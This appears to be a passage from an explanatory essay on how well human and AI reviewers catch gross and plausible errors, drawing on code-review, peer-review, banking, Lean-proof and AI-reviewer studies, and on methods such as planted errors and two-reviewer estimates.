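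An experiment with planted errors can answer the question that the records leave open, as long as someone rates how serious each error is. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, did this with 29 developers, who had an average of 11 years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 problems, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and faulty logic, in 12 small programs. They analysed 72 reviews, 24 under each of three conditions. The developers started either from scratch, from a review by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4), or from a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted problem.

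Two other developers rated the problems from 1 (no need to fix it before approving the code) to 3 (a showstopper). The planted problems averaged 2.2. When the researchers added these ratings to their statistical model, severity made no difference to whether the participants found a planted problem.

So the developers were not measurably worse or better at finding serious problems than less serious ones. This counts against the pessimistic claim, but it should worry anyone who expects reviewers to catch at least the dangerous mistakes. The result makes sense if readers notice errors that clash with what they know, because the clash need not be stronger when more is at stake. One of the planted bugs was in a program that converts numbers into other notations. For hexadecimal, it used base 8 instead of base 16, so it would print 255 as 377 instead of FF. This makes that part of the program useless,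 although the only mistake in the code is an 8 where there should be a 16.

The two raters often differed by a point, though they seldom gave opposite ratings, so the severity scores are imprecise. Most of the planted problems also scored 2 or 3, which left little difference in severity to detect. The researchers deliberately left out bugs that are very easy to spot, such as those that crash the program, so the test can't show whether gross errors would have been more or less harmful than the less obvious ones.

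Biro's small trial hints at something similar for AI output. The doctors missed the error involving the child's life-threatening ketoacidosis at least as often as they missed the other errors.

#### Longer lists of smaller problems

Comparing Tufano and colleagues' first two conditions also supports the pessimistic claim. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported an average of 11.8 problems per program, compared with 7.7 for those who started from scratch, but both groups found a median of 50% of the planted problems. The extra findings were mostly minor. The additional problems ChatGPT contributed had an average severity of 1.6, compared with 1.8 for the additional ones developers found themselves.

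One of ChatGPT's low-rated comments praised a piece of code as sound but said it might benefit from more explanation, although the code was already fairly clear. A reviewer can agree with a comment like that in a few seconds, and the comment makes the review look more thorough.

ChatGPT's reviews listed 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers who received them added very few of their own. They seem to have looked mainly at the code ChatGPT had flagged. Their final reviews covered 371 different lines of code in total, compared with 484 for the reviews written from scratch.

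A company that measured its reviews by the number of problems found would have recorded an improvement of about 50%. The harm left in the code would have fallen by much less, because reviews missed serious problems at the same rate as before.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably find more of the planted problems. The third condition suggests how developers would then perform, because those who received a complete list usually reported every planted problem. They readily accepted serious problems when the list included them, so the weakness seems to have been that ChatGPT missed some problems and developers were willing to look no further than its list.

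### Major errors in medical papers

The largest test that planted errors and graded them by severity comes from scientific publishing. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent the same three papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor errors into each paper. Between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each one, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishing.

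| Paper | Major errors found, out of nine | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third | 3.0 | 33% |

Some of the reviewers received training between papers, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but it had only a slight effect.

These catch rates are low for errors that could make a study worthless, and people often cite them as proof that peer review fails. They are weaker evidence that reviewers catch mostly the errors that matter least. That would require reviewers to catch a clearly larger share of minor errors than of major ones, and a reviewer who finds 29% of the major errors might find a larger or smaller share of the minor ones.

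However, the error that reviewers reported most often in all three papers, biased randomisation, is one of the most damaging a trial can have. In a fair trial, chance decides which patients get the new treatment. If doctors can influence the choice, they may give it to the healthier patients, which makes the treatment look better than it is. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

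Biased randomisation is also one of the best-known things to look for in a trial, which probably explains the result better than its seriousness does. Reviewers were particularly poor at detecting errors about the study's context. Like the pharmacist who knows the tablet sizes of apixaban, people seem to catch what they have learned to ask about. If a profession trains its members to ask about the most harmful errors, they will tend to catch them, even when those errors are hard for anyone else to see.

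#### When one catch is enough

Counting reported errors may also understate what reviewers noticed. In an earlier test, the *BMJ* put eight errors into a paper and sent it to about 300 reviewers, none of whom reported more than five. One reviewer, Trisha Greenhalgh, later wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had told the journal the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more. The experiment would have counted any error she left out as a miss.

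Her behaviour was sensible, because a journal that rejects a paper does not need a complete list of its faults. But it also distorts any comparison of how often reviewers catch serious and minor errors. A reviewer who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to mention a mislabelled table, so minor errors will seem harder to spot than they are.

The harm formula needs an adjustment for decisions like this. It treats each catch as removing one error, which is right when a doctor corrects a line in a letter. But when a reviewer's objection stops the whole document, one catch also prevents the harm from every other error in it. If a reviewer had a 29% chance of spotting each of nine major errors, independently of the others, the chance of spotting at least one would be about 95% (1 − 0.71⁹). The real figure was probably lower, because some reviewers were much better at finding errors than others,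 and the differences were larger than chance alone would produce.

This is less comforting for real papers, most of which do not contain nine major errors. If a paper has only one, the same reviewer has a 29% chance of finding it. Reviewers are therefore much better at stopping a bad paper than a good one with a single serious flaw. Similarly, a doctor who throws away any draft in which she finds an absurd line, and writes the letter herself, would get rid of the plausible errors in the worst drafts but would still send a draft whose only error is the apixaban dose.

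### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, a Citigroup employee credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A second employee, responsible for checking the transaction before the bank processed it, also missed the mistake, according to Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances an hour and a half after the payment posted, and the bank reversed the payment several hours later.

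The case looks like a clear counterexample to the idea that gross errors are both easy to catch and harmless, although no language model was involved. The amount was nearly 290 billion times too large. Anyone who read it would know it was wrong, yet the person responsible for checking it let it through. The checker either did not really read the number or read it without taking it in.

It is less clear how much harm the error could have done. *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (Reuters, 2025) reports that no money left the bank. According to *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280* (Shibu, 2025), Citigroup called the mistake an inputting error and said that a transaction of that size would not have gone through anyway. The bank has an interest in saying so, but the statement is plausible, since no bank has $81 trillion to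 pay out.

If that is right, the credit was like the 5,000 tablets. In theory it could have done enormous damage, but its size made that almost impossible. A mistaken credit of $81,000 would probably have been more dangerous, because the third employee could also have taken it for an ordinary payment, and the customer could have withdrawn the money before anyone noticed.

The case is more worrying as evidence about the bank's checks. *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) quotes an expert who described operational risk, the risk of losses from failed processes and human mistakes, as "still a ticking time bomb in banking". A checker who misses an $81 trillion error is unlikely to catch an $81,000 one. The publicity itself also did some harm. Shibu notes that regulators had already scrutinized and fined the bank over other recent errors.

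A stronger counterexample is the order for 39 antibiotic tablets at the San Francisco hospital. The nurse doubted the dose, but it was still small enough for a patient to swallow. Gross errors are probably most dangerous in this middle range, where a competent person would find them absurd but nothing physical or technical prevents anyone from carrying them out. AI agents widen that range because a computer can carry out an absurd instruction, such as deleting every customer record, in a second.

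### Where an extra minute helps most

Reviewers can choose where to look, and in the invented batch of 100 errors, most of the harm they miss comes from plausible errors. They miss 39 plausible errors, which would do 390 units of harm, and two gross errors, which would do between 4 and 100 units in total, depending on how harmful each one is. Even at 100 units, catching both gross errors would prevent no more harm than raising the catch rate for plausible errors from 35% to about 52%.

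Neglecting gross errors can still be harmful. Suppose each would do 50 units of harm, perhaps because an agent acts on the output immediately, and the reviewer skims for them so quickly that the catch rate falls from 95% to 80%. Eight gross errors would then get through instead of two, adding 300 units of harm. To make up for this, the reviewer would have to raise the catch rate for plausible errors from 35% to 85%. If a later reader would stop nearly all the gross errors, the same skimming would add almost no harm.

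Before reading a line, a reviewer does not know whether it contains an error, but often knows what would happen if it did. The benefit of an extra minute on a line is roughly:

benefit = chance the line is wrong × harm if missed × increase in the catch rate

Suppose the apixaban line is wrong in 2% of letters and an error there does 100 units of harm. Checking the drug chart for a minute raises the doctor's catch rate from 35% to 95%, which prevents 0.02 × 100 × 0.60 = 1.2 units of harm per letter on average. Suppose the clinic's floor is wrong in 5% of letters, and a minute with the hospital directory raises the catch rate from 0% to 100%. A patient who goes to the wrong floor loses only a few minutes, say 1 unit of harm, so this check prevents an average of 0.05 units per letter. Checking the drug chart therefore prevents 24 times as much harm, even though the doctor will usually find nothing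 to correct.

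## What finds the plausible errors that reading misses?

A doctor can find the wrong apixaban dose in a minute by checking the drug chart, which contradicts it. Rereading the letter adds no new information, so a doctor who missed the error once may well miss it again. To find most plausible errors, a reviewer needs something from outside the text, and what they need depends on the error.

### Matching the check to the error

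| Error | Check | Main cost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim credited to the wrong source | Open the source and find the claim | Several minutes per citation | Mistakes in the source itself |
| A bug in working code | Run the code on cases with known answers | Working out the right answers | Bugs in cases that nobody tries |
| A wrong figure | Recalculate it from the original data | Repeating part of the work | Wrong data or a wrong method |
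| A missing item | Go through a list of what the document needs | Writing a good list | Anything not on the list |

A search can expose an invented court case. If the case is real but a lawyer has overstated what it says, someone has to open the judgment and find the passage to catch the error, which takes far longer than reading the sentence that cites it.

Recalculation can expose a wrong number that looks normal. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in scientific papers to test AI systems that review them. One paper reported a method that was about 200 times faster than the old one and cut a calculation from 13 hours to 4 minutes. The researchers changed the 4 to a 6. Six minutes looks plausible, but 13 hours divided by 200 is 3.9 minutes. However, recalculating a result by the same method repeats any mistake in the method. The students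 who priced a wall for one worker instead of two would have got the same wrong bid every time, and needed to check the crew size in the brief.

Tests expose bugs only in the cases someone tries, so the apixaban program will pass until a tester enters a treatment that runs into a new month. The tests can also be faulty. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) re-examined short programs from an earlier study of AI code review. For one large group, the released code defined the tests but never ran them, so a faulty program could pass. Farrag audited the programs against the strongest public tests, then found defects in 79 that had passed.

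A list of required items helps reviewers catch omissions because it reminds them what should be there. The line "medicines to avoid with apixaban" makes a doctor think of ibuprofen, which the letter doesn't mention. A vague line such as "check the medicines" probably wouldn't help, because every medicine the letter does mention may be correct.

Lists can also produce false alarms, at least with AI reviewers. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 either a one-sentence request to review an astrophysics paper or a 471-word prompt naming four kinds of problem to look for. The longer prompt raised Claude's catch rate from 36.7% to 52.5%. But on clean copies of the papers, the share of its objections that were clearly wrong rose from 1.0% to 19.3%. Much more detailed instructions kept the higher catch rate and lowered that share to 5.2%.

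### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. A program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. The check doesn't depend on how convincing a step looks, so it rejects a false step that would fool an expert just as it rejects an absurd one.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in a Lean community blog post, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

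Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes. He also confirmed that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. This check is needed because an author could otherwise add an axiom that assumes the result.

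People still have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they care about. In this case the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, and experts had vetted it. Alpöge therefore couldn't have worded it to suit his proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out. Two independent tools confirmed that he had proved exactly that statement.

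Newly written statements carry more risk. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of a standard theorem, that every continuous function on a compact set (such as a closed interval) reaches a maximum. One version is right, and another is false because it omits the condition that the set contains at least one point. The third is trivially true but unrelated to the theorem, so Lean would accept a proof of it. All three look reasonable at a glance. *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates mathematics into Lean, prompts its model to compare the original with the translation clause by clause, because such mismatches "all survive the compiler".

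A translation can even remove the error the check was supposed to find. In tests of *LeanSide* (2026), which translates students' proofs into Lean, experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes did not match. Lean could not compile the faulty step, so the system repaired it while translating.

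Software developers face the same problem when they prove that a program meets its specification, the exact description of what it should do. Suppose the specification for the apixaban program requires 10 mg during the first seven days after admission instead of the first seven days of treatment. A valid proof would then guarantee the wrong dose for some patients. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) cites studies of industrial projects in which specification mistakes made up a substantial share of the problems found. Still, reading one statement carefully is much easier than checking 17 million lines.

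### From CriticGPT to current AI reviewers

Lean can't check ordinary prose such as a discharge letter. A more general approach is to ask another language model to look for errors. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. According to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more planted bugs than paid human reviewers, who spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. The researchers warned that these reviewers did not represent the best human performance, since they knew Python but sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge a task required.

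Zubeldia and colleagues tested later systems by planting 357 errors in 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, at three levels they called subtle, clear and blatant. A subtle numerical error might be a small change in the second decimal place, and a blatant one might be percentages that add up to 115%. Twelve AI systems reviewed the altered papers and clean copies. The table gives average catch rates, leaving out two small systems that found almost nothing.

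| Type of error | Papers | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Astrophysics | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| | Machine learning | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | Astrophysics | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| | Machine learning | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | Astrophysics | 47% | 40% | 59% |
| | Machine learning | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General | Astrophysics | 54% | 41% | 69% |
| | Machine learning | 71% | 45% | 81% |

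The systems usually caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones, but these labels do not match the distinction between gross and plausible errors. In the "general" rows, the subtle errors included typing mistakes, and the blatant ones included invented evidence that appeared nowhere else in the paper. The systems found the typing mistakes more often than the invented evidence, as human proofreaders probably would have.

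The difference is even clearer in the citation rows. A blatant citation error might reverse the cited paper's conclusion. Anyone with both papers open would see it immediately, but to someone with only the citing paper it may look like an ordinary sentence. On average, the systems missed three quarters of these errors in astrophysics.

The three strongest systems did much better, catching between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors overall. These rates are not directly comparable with the 29% to 33% of major errors that the *BMJ*'s reviewers found, because the papers and errors were different, and Zubeldia and colleagues did not give their altered papers to human reviewers. AI judges decided which errors each system had found. A researcher who checked their decisions on one paper agreed with 96% of them.

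#### What retrieving the sources adds

The researchers' own system, Skepthical, has to download and read the papers behind the claims it checks. It caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. In machine learning, it caught 53.3%, but the best of the others caught 60.0%. The models had apparently learned enough of that field's literature to recognise many errors without opening the papers.

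One of the other systems, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, could also have downloaded the cited papers, but the astrophysics logs show that it never did. It ran calculations when its instructions were detailed, and it caught 91.1% of the errors in numbers there, compared with 79.1% for the same model without tools. So even when a check is available, someone has to make sure that it is carried out.

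Skepthical took about 24 minutes and cost $2.41 per paper, compared with about two minutes and $0.55 for a single model with similar instructions. It still missed about half of the citation errors, mostly because it never selected the relevant claims for checking.

On clean papers, 2.8% of Skepthical's objections in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning were clearly wrong. For most systems, the share was below 10%. Objections to mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of these were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. All these percentages are shares of the objections, not of the correct passages, so they measure how often a comment would waste an author's time.

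Skepthical's overall advantage is less certain than its advantage on astrophysics citations. It caught 70.6% of all the errors in astrophysics, while GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt caught 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, a larger share of GPT-5.5's objections were false.

### Errors that no AI system found

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly every error in a first set, so Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measurement.

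The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed the details of the authors' preregistration, a public plan filed before a study begins, and their statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

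Human readers also have trouble noticing omissions, but a person with a list of required disclosures could find this one in a minute. An AI reviewer with the same list probably could too, although Litvak did not test that.

The total of 93 makes combining systems look better than it would be in practice. The 11 systems in Litvak's ranking made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many must have been duplicates, and some pointed to real faults that Litvak had not planted. But Litvak did not measure how many comments were wrong, so the study can't show whether an author would find the 93 errors among them or give up. GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments to find 71 errors.

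A larger test had similar results. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, and the best system caught 71.6% of them. Six models working within the same system caught 83.3% between them. The best system caught 83.3% of false claims and 85.2% of errors in experimental design or analysis, but only 47.3% of small changes to the mathematics, such as a reversed sign. The surrounding argument reads just as fluently with a sign reversed, so a reviewer has to work through the equation to notice the error.

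Planted errors also need checking. Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of the errors they had planted and judged that 33 were valid errors, five were ambiguous and two were not errors. Some apparent misses in such tests may therefore be correct decisions.

When the researchers offered their system to the public, users complained most often about false alarms. These accounted for 109 of the 283 comments that users voted down, and another 49 were trivial. Users voted on only 2.5% of comments, so these counts are better evidence of what annoyed people than of how often the system was wrong.

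### AI reviewers of code

The best recent evidence on code comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected 1,000 real bugs from 98 open-source projects and asked AI agents to review the changes that had introduced them, without telling the agents that there was a bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change became part of the product and missed the other half, which were found later.

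Claude Opus 5 described 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, at an average cost of $2.97 and in about ten minutes. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months earlier, found 47.7% of all the bugs. These systems improve quickly, so the newest models may do better.

The agents' odds of finding a bug were about 2.6 times higher when the changed lines alone revealed it. Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on two large private company projects, where far fewer bugs could be seen from the changed lines alone.

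Running code is the best way to check it, but agents spent only 8% of their steps running anything and about 75% reading and searching. They opened the faulty file in 95.6% of attempts but correctly identified the bug in 56.2%, so most failures came from misjudging code they had opened. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the author's description both said what it was supposed to do. In another, Opus 5 used the faulty line as the standard for judging the rest of the file. AI reviewers can accept a plausible account just as people do. Barres and colleagues saw a related weakness in their AI judges, which objected in 82% of readings when an agent had failed at least four checks but in only 32% when it had failed one.

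People eventually found all the bugs in this benchmark, so the results can't show how well agents detect errors that everyone misses. The benchmark also doesn't count false alarms. Another recent benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), scores both the share of known defects an agent finds and the share of its comments that a developer could act on.

Farrag's results show why it matters how often a reviewer rejects correct work. Six models reviewed short programs and had to explain and fix any fault they found. After corrections to the benchmark's labels, they accepted 0.8% of the faulty programs and rejected 5.9% of the correct ones. If 10 of 100 programs are faulty, a reviewer with these error rates will reject about 9.9 faulty programs and 5.3 correct ones (90 × 0.059), so about a third of its rejections are false alarms. If only one in 100 is faulty, it will reject about one faulty program and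 5.8 correct ones, so roughly six out of seven rejections are false alarms, even though its error rates are the same. Developers who see mostly false alarms may stop reading the reviewer's reports.

### How AI help can reduce human corrections

If people and AI systems find different errors, a person with AI help should do better than either alone. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a study led by Sampura Research with co-authors at Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They used 3,957 questions on tasks such as checking facts, spotting unsafe plans and detecting deception by AI systems. For each question, they took the most common answer from three online workers.

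In one version of the help, Anthropic's model Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. On questions where Sonnet's own answer was wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. Yet their accuracy across all questions barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%.

Both can be true because Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, and the help made people more accurate on those. The table converts the percentages into correct answers per 1,000 questions.

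| | Questions | People right without help | People right with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| Sonnet wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

With help, people gained 48 right answers where Sonnet was right and lost 56 where it was wrong. The net loss is only 8, but the lost answers matter more to someone who already has Sonnet's answers and needs a reviewer to correct the 347 it got wrong. Useful corrections on those questions fell by 44%. A reviewer who copied Sonnet every time would score 65.3%, better than people did with or without help, but would correct none of Sonnet's errors.

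Showing several answers did not solve the problem. On the questions about deception, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another listed answer was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. The other form of help, in which Google's Gemini divided each question into smaller ones, raised overall accuracy to 64.5%. But where Gemini was wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

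The study compared groups of answers but didn't establish that the help caused the difference. The suggestion people saw wasn't always Sonnet's own answer. The researchers chose tasks on which models scored below 70%, so the balance would be different on easier tasks. But the pattern fits other evidence, including Tufano's study, in which developers looked mainly at the code ChatGPT had flagged.

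A reviewer could avoid some of this influence by recording a judgement before seeing the AI's. Software could also show the reviewer evidence without a verdict. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence but not the model's conclusion. For the discharge letter, the software could show the treatment's start date and the dosing rule beside the apixaban line instead of a message that the dose is correct.

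### Testing a review process with planted errors

A hospital can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in the drafts they review. It should plant both gross and plausible errors and score them separately, because a single catch rate would depend mostly on the mix. For example, if it plants 20 of each in a few hundred letters, and the doctors catch 19 of the gross errors and seven of the plausible ones, their catch rates are 95% and 35%.

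Twenty errors are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. If 7 of 20 plausible errors are caught, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 18% to 57%. If 35 of 100 are caught, the interval narrows to between 26% and 45%.

Someone other than the reviewers should confirm that each planted error is wrong and that a competent doctor could find it with the records available. The hospital also needs a reliable way to remove every planted error before a letter goes out. It should spread the errors thinly, because reviewers who meet one in every fifth letter may become more alert than they are in ordinary work. The hospital should also count false alarms in the correct letters.

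### Estimating what is left from two reviewers

The number of errors can also be estimated without planting any. Two people review the same letters without seeing each other's comments, and the overlap between their findings gives the estimate. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two catches.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If she is equally good at finding the errors that the first reviewer missed, her 24 are 60% of the total, so there are 40 errors:

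estimated total = first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors ÷ errors both found = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together they found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), which leaves an estimated four still to be found. Someone has to remove the false alarms before doing the calculation, because they tend to appear on only one list and would make the estimated total too high.

The method assumes that the reviewers are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to find an error the first found than one the first missed. A mix of gross and plausible errors breaks this assumption even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose there are 100 gross errors and 100 plausible ones, and each reviewer catches 90% of the gross errors and 30% of the plausible ones.

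| | Gross | Plausible | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by each reviewer | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Found by both | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| Different errors found | 99 | 51 | 150 |
| Estimated number left | 1 | 49 | 10 |

The estimate in the last column is 10 remaining errors, but the true number is 50. The reviewers agree on most of the gross errors, which makes the review look much more complete than it is. Estimating gross and plausible errors separately gives the right answer here. In practice, some plausible errors are easier to find than others, so even the separate estimates will usually be too low.

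The code-review results of Yang and colleagues can be used to test this method on real bugs. Human reviewers had caught 500 of the 1,000 known bugs, and Claude Opus 5 caught 719, including 398 of those 500. The formula estimates the total as 500 × 719 ÷ 398, or about 903 bugs. The reviewers and Claude together caught 821, so the estimate implies that they missed about 82. They actually missed 179.

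The method works better if the two reviewers tend to miss different errors. Shi and colleagues measured how closely reviewers' mistakes coincided, on a scale where zero means no more often than chance and one means always. Two AI models scored 0.60, and a person and a model scored 0.41. A person and a model are therefore a better pair than two models, but they are still not independent. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, Skepthical and Claude Code found the same errors in citations and numbers hardly more often than by chance, probably because the two systems checked for them so differently.

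The overlap between two reviewers' findings can't reveal a kind of error that neither could find. If two of Litvak's systems had agreed perfectly, the formula would have estimated that no errors remained, even with all seven omissions still in the papers. Planted errors are a better test for such errors, provided that whoever plants them thinks to include omissions.

### What a quick look is still good for

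A quick look at AI output can give false confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced code with hidden defects. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. They made general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

Even so, a sanity check takes little time and catches many errors that need no other check. It is most valuable when the output takes effect immediately. Someone who glances at a price list before it goes live can stop the £9 sofa, whereas a test will stop it only if somebody has written a rule about unlikely prices. A sanity check can also save time on slower checks, because a doctor who sees "Take 5,000 tablets a day" can send the draft back before opening the drug chart.

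A quick look can also reveal that the whole document is wrong for its purpose, because it belongs to another patient or answers the wrong question. Its citations, calculations and tests can all still be correct.

Full human reviews have a similar strength. Nguyen and colleagues compared comments by people and AI systems on 70 conference papers. People wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether it contained anything new. Those people had read the papers properly, so a glance won't do as well. But someone who only glances at the work can still ask whether it is worth checking.

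Anyone who gives a document a quick look should record it as only a quick look. If the ward doctor writes "read for obvious mistakes, apixaban dose checked against the chart", the family doctor knows that the dose is safe to copy and that nobody has checked other details, such as which floor the clinic is on.
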